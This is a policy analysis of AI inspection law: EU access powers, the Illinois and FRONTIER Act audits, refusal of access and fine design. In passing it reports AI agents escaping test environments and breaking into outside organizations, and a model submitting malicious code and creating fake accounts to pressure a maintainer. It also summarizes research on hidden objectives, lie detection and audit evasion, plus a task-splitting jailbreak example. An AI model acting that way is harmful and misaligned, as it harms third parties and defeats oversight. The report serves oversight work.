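# Enforcing AI inspections: penalties for refusing access and routes from audit findings to regulators

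## AI inspections and the authorities behind them

An AI inspection is an examination of an AI model, or of how a company manages the model's risks, by someone outside that company. The developer is the company that builds the model, called the "provider" in EU law. The evaluator is whoever examines it, which may be a public body, a private firm or a single researcher. Some evaluators only send the model questions through the same interface as any customer and study the replies. Others examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine its outputs, or they read source code and internal records and interview staff. An evaluator's access is what it may see and use.

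Developers test their own models too, but they profit from releasing them, and an outsider who has only the company's word cannot tell a careful test from a hurried one. Governments have therefore begun to write outside examination into law, mostly with very large accidents and attacks in mind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a state law of 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following: help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the federal bill adds cyber weapons); carry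 out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harms such as racial discrimination in hiring, however many applicants are affected.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A regulator with a statutory right of entry can examine a developer without being invited, much as a food inspector can enter a kitchen. For AI, this right is usually a power to demand documents and run tests on the model, and seldom involves physically entering premises. The leading example of such a regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

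Other laws require the developer to hire an auditor instead of sending a government inspector. An auditor judges the developer against a stated standard and reports the result. The developer pays for the audit, as companies pay the accountants who check their books, so the auditor is judging its own client. To limit this conflict of interest, Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the results. The federal bill would set the same two conditions for its yearly audit. It would also require the largest developers to retain a government-licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO). To be licensed, an IVO would have to satisfy the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are sound.

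The standard an auditor applies matters as much as who the auditor is. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the state's rules on its "frontier AI framework", the document setting out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Those rules list the topics the framework must address but set no level of safety, so a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it could pass. An IVO would have to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The bill's benchmark is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a far more contestable judgment than whether a company followed its own document.

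The remaining kind of evaluator examines a model at the developer's invitation, on terms the two have negotiated. It may be a research institute, a specialist firm, or a public body that tests models without statutory authority. It may see a great deal, possibly more than a regulator would think to ask for, but it cannot compel the developer to give it access.

### From access to a binding order

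An inspection can force a developer to change only if four things happen in order. First, the evaluator gets the access the task requires. It then uses that access to reach a finding, which is a conclusion about the model or the developer's practices, with supporting evidence. Someone delivers the finding to an authority with power over the developer. Finally, the authority issues a legally binding order, for instance to repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer may fix the fault voluntarily at any point, and often has good commercial reasons to, so the four steps matter when it is unwilling.

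Harrow, an invented company, sells a model that refuses to help with computer break-ins unless the user splits the job into small, harmless-looking pieces. It will then plan an entire attack on a hospital's network. An audit could fail to stop this in several ways. The auditor might get only a few hours on the public interface and never try splitting up a task, so the flaw stays hidden. It might have generous access but no staff who understand hospital networks well enough to judge whether the plan would work, so its report calls the result inconclusive. It might prove the flaw under a contract that lets it report only to Harrow, whose managers read the report and do nothing. Or the report might reach a ministry whose lawyers conclude that it may write to the company but not order it to do anything. In each case, Harrow keeps selling the model, and no authority has told it to stop.

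The AI Office can both examine a model and demand a correction, so it can act on its own findings. An auditor's recommendations do not usually bind the developer, so their effect depends largely on whether the statute requires the report to go to a body that can make binding decisions. An evaluator who works by agreement may need the company's consent both to get access and to share its findings with outsiders.

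### The laws in force

The EU's power to inspect AI dates from 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office directly oversees general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind many tools and services, and can take steps ranging from requesting documents to issuing fines. National authorities supervise other AI systems within their borders. All developers of general-purpose models have some duties under the Act, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European list of such risks is wider than the American definition, since it includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A package of amendments has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to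 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Illinois has the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes. The law, Public Act 104-0538, began as Senate Bill 315. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers must be audited, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. These developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, and must publish a framework and retain an auditor from 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that has 90 days to retain an auditor. The Attorney General administers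 the law together with a single agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If that agency designates a federal law whose audits are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, a developer may satisfy the Illinois requirements by complying with the federal law.

California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks, but not to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety disclosures but not audits, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

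### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute yet requires any of this. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do so for three tiers of developer. Each higher tier would also have the duties of the tier below it. The revenue and spending figures in the table cover the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Outside examination | When it would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
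| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None required | – |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by an IVO | One year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on the work, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |

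The IVO assessments have no fixed start date because nobody can hold an IVO license yet. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. If the department used all of that time, the assessments could not become compulsory until about a year and a half after enactment, or later if no qualified applicant came forward. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation, which could reduce the number of companies covered, but only Congress could lower them.

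Section 9 of the bill would preempt state and local law by barring states and cities from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The auditing area includes any requirement that a developer open its models, weights, training data or source code to an outside assessor. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over state government purchasing. Because the clause says "new", existing statutes could arguably survive. The sponsors evidently meant to displace them, however, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

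Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would bind the states from the day of enactment, while the federal audit would begin a year later. If the bill became law in the spring of 2027, for example, Section 9 would end the Illinois audit requirement before any audit had taken place, and the federal audit would not start until the spring of 2028.

The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the preemption bill, presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made a broader case for preemption at a Washington panel on 1 December, warning that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of AI law in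 general, but it is a weak argument against frontier audits, because the Illinois audit duty does not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected there to a three-year preemption provision, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from an earlier text, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models, with the preemption ending after three years unless Congress renewed it.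 Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills. Section 9 of the bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives is narrower in subject but has no expiry date.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the Committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers from January, which gave them a reason to hold out for a stronger bill. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. It would expand independent verification and set up an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame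 and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Politico reporting that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may advance the bill without him. The revised text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9925 before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

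The revision would also turn section 9 into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide this. The existing thresholds already make it hard to tell which law is more protective. A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the July bill. The reverse would be true for one with $40 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same period.

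## What counts as refusing access

"Refusal" here means any act or omission by which a developer keeps an evaluator from the access the task requires, including delay and partial access. A law that punishes refusal needs a narrower test, because a court must be able to tell a refusal from an ordinary dispute over terms. At a minimum, someone with a legal right to access must have requested it, specifying the model, the kind of access and a deadline, and the developer must have failed to meet the request. The failure must also be the developer's own doing, so a company that obeys a government order to keep foreigners away from its model should be treated differently from one that is protecting its sales.

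### How a developer can refuse

Suppose a regulator asks to test whether a model sold by Harrow, an invented company, will plan an attack on a hospital. Harrow could obstruct the test in several ways. It could reject the request, or accept it and then spend five months negotiating the contract while customers already use the model. It could give access only to last year's model, which can't plan such an attack. It could provide the right model but allow only fifty queries a day, when producing one attack plan takes several hundred. It could withhold the records in which its own staff noted the flaw. It could also require testers to submit every question for approval beforehand, which would let its engineers stop the model from answering each one.

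A written refusal needs no further proof. Delay counts as refusal only if the evaluator set a deadline and the company missed it. If the company provides an older model than the one requested, the evaluator can easily detect this as long as the request named the version. Naming it matters because companies replace their models every few months. A cap on queries counts as refusal only if the evaluator needs more queries to answer the question, and showing that takes a technical argument. Conditions on access are the hardest to judge, because the same condition can both protect a trade secret and interfere with a test.

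Several of these limits can apply at once. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand by both sides, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR had accepted those terms and had no legal right to better ones, so no penalty could apply. An inspector with a statutory right of access would have good reason to call the same terms a refusal, at least if the inspection concerned how that model behaves.

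### What each kind of access can show

Querying a model can prove that it is able to give a dangerous answer, but not that it is unable to. An evaluator that also sees the probabilities the model assigned to each word can tell how close the model came to a different answer. Hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between question and reply, can reveal that a reply does not match what the model computed. With the weights, an evaluator can run the model on its own machines and retrain it, for example to find out what it would do if someone stripped out its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Company records and interviews can answer questions that queries cannot, such as whether staff ran the safety tests the company promised in its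 framework.

However, an evaluator sometimes needs more data or compute rather than more access. Goyal and colleagues treat these as three resources, where data is how many queries or examples the evaluator has and compute is how large a program it can train to do the audit. They pick an audit question whose answer they already know, then train a small neural network, called a probe, to answer it with each combination of the three resources. They score every probe on cases it has not seen and draw curves through the combinations that score equally well. Some curves show that an evaluator can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse. If extra access leaves the score unchanged, the evaluator gains nothing by demanding it.

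One of their examples concerns a dishonest developer. When the auditor sends a query to a yes-or-no model, the developer secretly returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flips while the model's apparent confidence stays about the same. The probe has to tell the honest responses from the swapped ones. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small yes-or-no models and set some aside for the final test. They measured success as the probability that the probe scores a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

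With only the yes or no, the probe scored about 0.5. Raising queries to 1,400 per model did not help, nor did making the probe two hundred times larger. Adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carries traces of the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped only when the probe had more than the yes or no, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 per model. A developer that offered unlimited yes-or-no queries and nothing else would therefore have given this auditor no way to answer the question. These were toy models with five input numbers each, so the figures will not carry over to a frontier model. They are also minimums, since a better method might score higher with the same access.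 The probe failed for a general reason, though, which is that a yes or no contains no sign of which input produced it.

The other two examples came out differently. Measuring how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people mainly required more queries and more computing power. Access to internals reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas using a larger probe reduced it by up to 0.10. In detecting lies told by four openly available language models, probes with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. But even with full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, so an evaluator with full access may still be unable to certify that a model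 is honest.

A law on refusal that set a fixed list of required access would be too strict for some audits and too lax for others. With only the text of the replies, the lie detector scored 0.91 on one language model and 0.78 on another, so the access needed to answer even a single question varies by model. It would be better for the law to require whatever access the audit's stated question needs, and to make someone responsible for deciding what that is.

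### The European definition

The strictest legal definition now in force, Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), takes this route and adds detail to a power that the AI Act grants in general terms. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has gathered are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating large-scale risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to give access. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

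Article 2 applies once the Commission adopts a formal decision requesting access. The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions for access, and it may set minimum connection speeds. Access may include queries through an interface, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and evaluators may be able to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint will "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The developer must provide all this "without undue delay" and within the time limit.

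Under such a decision, all of Harrow's tactics would be legally risky. Five months of contract talks would overrun the deadline, and last year's model would not be the "model concerned". If the Commission had set a minimum query speed, the cap of fifty queries would breach it. If not, Harrow would have to argue that the cap was not a material obstacle. Requiring advance approval of every question would be hard to defend on any reading.

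The word "materially" leaves room for dispute, and the experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest how to settle it. Withholding the hidden layers would materially obstruct an evaluator trying to catch swapped responses, but would hardly affect one comparing average predictions between groups. Evaluators who can cite results like these have a much stronger case than those who simply want more access.

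A larger limit is that Article 2 has no effect until the Commission adopts a decision, so informal talks do not trigger it. The Commission has moved cautiously on the most prominent case, the incidents of summer 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organizations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although it plans formal proceedings. This sequence fits the AI Act, which allows a compliance evaluation only after documents have proved insufficient.

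### "Reasonably necessary" in the American texts

The Illinois General Assembly and the U.S. House of Representatives bill both use the phrase "reasonably necessary" where the Commission would write a list. The bill uses it twice, for the yearly audit and for the IVO's assessments.

| | EU, Article 2 | Illinois audit (from 2028) | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
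| What the evaluator may get | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies, up to employee-level access or more | "All materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, with materials unredacted |
| When | By the deadline in the decision | No timing stated | "Timely" | "Timely", on request |
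| Limits the developer may set | None that materially impede the evaluation | Security protocols, such as on-site review and bans on notes or copies | As in Illinois | Reasonable protocols, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |

How much access is reasonably necessary depends on the task. An Illinois auditor can check compliance with the framework rules largely on paper. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework, which is difficult to judge without talking to them. But the statute grants access only to "materials", and a company could argue that this covers neither interviews nor sessions with the model. The federal bill avoids this problem by explicitly including personnel and systems. An IVO would need still more access, since it could hardly judge a model's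 safeguards without testing the model.

Neither American text names anyone to decide what is necessary when the two sides disagree. In practice the developer would decide first, by opening its files or not. The auditor would then have to choose whether to press a client that pays it, and a court might rule months later. In the EU, the Commission decides first, and the developer has to contest the decision. A long dispute therefore hurts the auditor in Illinois and the developer in Europe.

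The security clauses raise a similar difficulty. Under the Illinois law and the bill's yearly audit, a developer may impose protocols to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information and cybersecurity, as well as national security and public safety. It may forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy or remove documents, and may insist on review at its own premises. Each rule is defensible, but neither clause limits the rules to what is necessary or requires them to leave the audit workable. An auditor who must compare thousands of pages of test logs from memory has access only in a formal sense. The IVO clause is better drafted because it requires protocols to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. Oddly, it covers only trade secrets and business information, omitting the cybersecurity and national-security grounds that the same bill allows in the ordinary audit. An IVO would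 at least have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

### The dispute over Mythos

The most instructive real case is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic announced a preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release so that a small group of partners could repair flaws before attackers found them. About 40 organizations got access, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The only one outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements. It published its evaluation within a week, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. The evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks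 with many steps.

The European Commission, by contrast, had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by May without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered a comparable model. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Without a known request there is no clear refusal, and the AI Office would not have the power to demand access for more than two months. Still, Anthropic itself chose to keep Mythos from European officials at this point, since Washington had not yet issued its export order.

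In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of wrangling over the type and scope of that access followed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Info.sk adds that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return. Outsiders cannot tell which side caused the delay, and there was no legal deadline to measure it against. ENISA also could not have made an enforceable request, because the power under Article 92 belongs to the AI Office and the Commission.

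A US government order then disrupted the talks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered it to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the order and notes that Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). During those weeks the US government was the one refusing access, so fining Anthropic could not have opened the model to ENISA. The restriction also affected other governments. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US information before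 any similar action (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026).

Responsibility is harder to assign after the order ended. Bloomberg described foreign institutions' access as still "in limbo". The Commission could have adopted a formal decision from 2 August, but Bloomberg reported only negotiations. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, but ENISA did not get it. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Whether this was a refusal depends on what ENISA was trying to find out. It had complete access if it was studying Mythos 5, but the wrong version if it was studying the strongest hacking tool that Anthropic then supplied to anyone. A formal decision naming the version would have settled whether this was a refusal.

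Even then, Anthropic might have had a defense. The AI Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and Anthropic could argue that this excludes a model available only to selected American partners. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as covering models before release, so that argument would be contested.

In the British case, the institute had no legal right to access. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* later reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The company had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home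 and abroad, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, and some British officials suspected that the decision followed an American request.

That suspicion gained some support later in September, when news reports said the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from British testers until a US review was complete. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The reports do not show that the same request explains the first time. OpenAI had let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra only days before its release, and ENISA had that model too, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. So at the start of September, Washington was evidently not stopping American companies in general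 from sharing new models with foreign testers. Either Washington made a request about Mythos 5.1 in particular or Anthropic made the decision itself, and the public evidence does not show which.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was again testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the others, so his announcement did not confirm that Mythos 5.1 was included. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

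### When a developer has good reason to withhold

Some reasons for withholding a model like Mythos are serious. Anyone who copies the weights can keep the model permanently and strip out its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train a cheaper imitation or get around its safeguards. The evaluator may also be careless. During cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

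That incident justifies demanding secure test environments, but not leaving the tests to developers. The institute has since done extensive work on isolating and monitoring its tests. Developers' laboratories are not obviously safer, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations during the companies' own testing in the same year.

The usual answer to fears of theft and leaked secrets is to have vetted evaluators work in a secure room at the developer's premises, on machines the developer controls, and leave without copies. Under EU rules, before the European Commission appoints an outside expert, it must also assess the expert's information security and look at any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and a developer can object to a particular expert if it gives reasons. These measures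 address most of the objection about trade secrets, particularly for source code and internal records, which an evaluator can read without taking them away.

They also let the developer watch the evaluator. Tests run on the developer's machines are logged, and its engineers could use the logs to fix the tested examples without fixing the underlying fault. Switching off the logs would prevent this, but a company also relies on them to notice when someone is stealing its model, and a thief could use an evaluator's stolen password as easily as a customer's. Article 2 addresses this by allowing the Commission to switch off logging only as far as the evaluation needs. A sealed record that neither side could open unless it suspected a leak might meet both needs, though the regulation does not provide for one.

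Secure rooms do not resolve an objection based on nationality. The June US order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, so a vetted ENISA expert could not have used Mythos 5 even under guard at Anthropic's headquarters. If the US government issued such an order again while a formal EU decision was in force, the company could obey only one of them, and Article 2 makes no exception for that conflict.

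## Fines for refusing access

A developer that receives a request for access can open its model or refuse. If it looks only at the money, it will refuse when

p·F + C < q·L

F is the fine for refusing, and p is the chance the authority imposes it. C is every other cost of refusing, such as legal fees and business lost from alarmed customers. L is what the developer would lose if inspectors found a fault, including fines, repairs and lost sales, and q is the chance they would find one.

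Suppose Harrow, the invented company whose model will plan an attack on a hospital, puts L at €800 million and q at 10%. Letting inspectors in would then cost it €80 million on average. If refusing carries a 50% chance of a €100 million fine, plus €10 million in other costs, it costs €60 million on average, so Harrow refuses. With a fine of €200 million, refusing would cost €110 million on average, and Harrow would let the inspectors in.

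That result depends on Harrow not knowing about the flaw. If its own engineers have already found it, q is close to 100% and an inspection costs nearly the full €800 million, so Harrow would rather risk a €200 million fine than let the inspectors in. The regulator cannot see q. If it sets the fine to suit an average developer, the companies with something to hide will still refuse, which defeats the purpose of inspecting. To deter them, the fine has to be large enough even when q is 100%, so p·F + C must exceed L. For Harrow that means a fine above €1.58 billion, since half of that plus €10 million is €800 million. The expected cost of refusing therefore has to exceed the cost of the worst finding the inspectors are likely to make, and the lower the chance of punishment, the larger the fine has to be.

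The inequality also assumes that a refusal hides the fault for good. Often it only delays discovery, because a court orders access, an employee reports the fault or a customer finds it by accident. If h is the chance that the fault stays hidden, the gain from refusing falls to h·q·L, so an authority that can get access despite a refusal needs much smaller fines than one that can only punish. With h at one in four, Harrow would save €200 million by refusing if it knew about the fault, and a fine above €380 million would be enough to deter it.

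### The European ceiling

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies only to developers with turnover below €500 million. The maximum fine is the same for failing to give access for an evaluation, breaking the AI Act's substantive rules, withholding or falsifying requested information, and ignoring a demand for corrective measures.

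An equal ceiling does not meet the condition above. A developer that admits inspectors and has a serious fault risks the 3% fine plus repairs, lost sales and perhaps an order to withdraw the model, while one that refuses risks the 3% fine and any other consequences of refusing. The Commission could later fine the developer that refused for the hidden fault as well, since Article 101 lists the two offenses separately, but it would first have to prove the fault without the access it was denied.

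The fine would probably be well below the ceiling. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the offense. It must also take account of the developer's commitments, including any under the EU's code of practice for these models. These conditions would help somewhat if a company withheld a model because its own government had ordered it to, as the US government ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. The company would still have missed the deadline, but the Commission could hardly treat it like one that withheld a model to protect its sales.

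### From a missed deadline to a fine

The process begins with a formal decision that requests access and sets a deadline. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the developer may ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. Once the deadline has passed, the Commission may open proceedings. It then sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes.

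At that stage the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents, and they may not pass the contents on to their client. After considering the reply, the Commission either closes the case or imposes the fine. The developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

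In principle the Commission could complete all this within a few months of the access decision, but its only time limit is a five-year limitation period. The period runs from the offense or, if the refusal continues, from the day it ends. Every request for information or access restarts it, as do an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time during which a case is before the Court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and each step it takes to enforce payment restarts that period.

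A developer therefore can't avoid a fine by waiting, but these periods are long compared with the life of a model. If the Commission fined Harrow in the fourth year, the model it had refused access to would probably have been off the market for three years.

### Whether the Commission can charge by the day

A penalty that grows every day puts more pressure on a refusing developer than a single fine, because the developer can always save money by giving in. Article 101 uses the phrase "fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation repeats it in its rules on limitation periods. Readers could easily take this wording to mean that the Commission can charge a developer for each day it withholds a model.

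The Commission cannot impose periodic penalty payments under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, because the sentence that confers the power to penalise covers only fines. Periodic penalty payments appear further down, in the rule on how to fix the amount, and the mention looks like a drafting leftover. The implementing regulation cannot add the power, since the Commission may use it to set procedures under the Act but not to give itself a penalty that the Act does not contain.

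In July 2026 the EU's package of amendments gave the AI Office an explicit power to impose periodic penalty payments in relation to certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. According to the text of *Article 75c* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office may use these payments to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal request for information or give complete answers to inspectors. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover for each day. The recitals of the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, treat this power as part of the supervision of systems and discuss the Commission's competence over models separately. Although lawmakers wrote a daily penalty for systems, they did not add one to Article 101.

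The two regimes overlap, so the Commission can partly get around the gap. According to Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the AI Office has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also has exclusive authority over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* page, the AI Office may order the operator of such a system to give access to it and explain it, and may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the company obstructs an on-site inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

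The AI Office could therefore test a chatbot under threat of daily penalties and learn a good deal about the model inside it. But it can open an investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the system breaks the Act, and the rules for systems are separate from the duties to limit large-scale risks, which apply to models. If a developer uses a model only internally, there is no such product to test. The procedure is also unfinished. The Commission published draft rules on access to the file and limitation periods on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

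### How likely a European fine is

A 3% ceiling on fines deters developers only if they expect the Commission to use it, and so far they have reason to doubt that it will. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback for when dialogue falls short. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

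The AI Office quickly sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a company into thinking it may ignore the request. Companies have no duty to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but under Article 101 they can be fined for failing to comply with a request about a model, whatever its title.

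As part of its inquiry into the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents, the Commission wrote to both companies in October and may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The same report warns that an investigation could worsen relations with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A regulator that expects fines to provoke a trade dispute will impose fewer of them, and developers can anticipate this.

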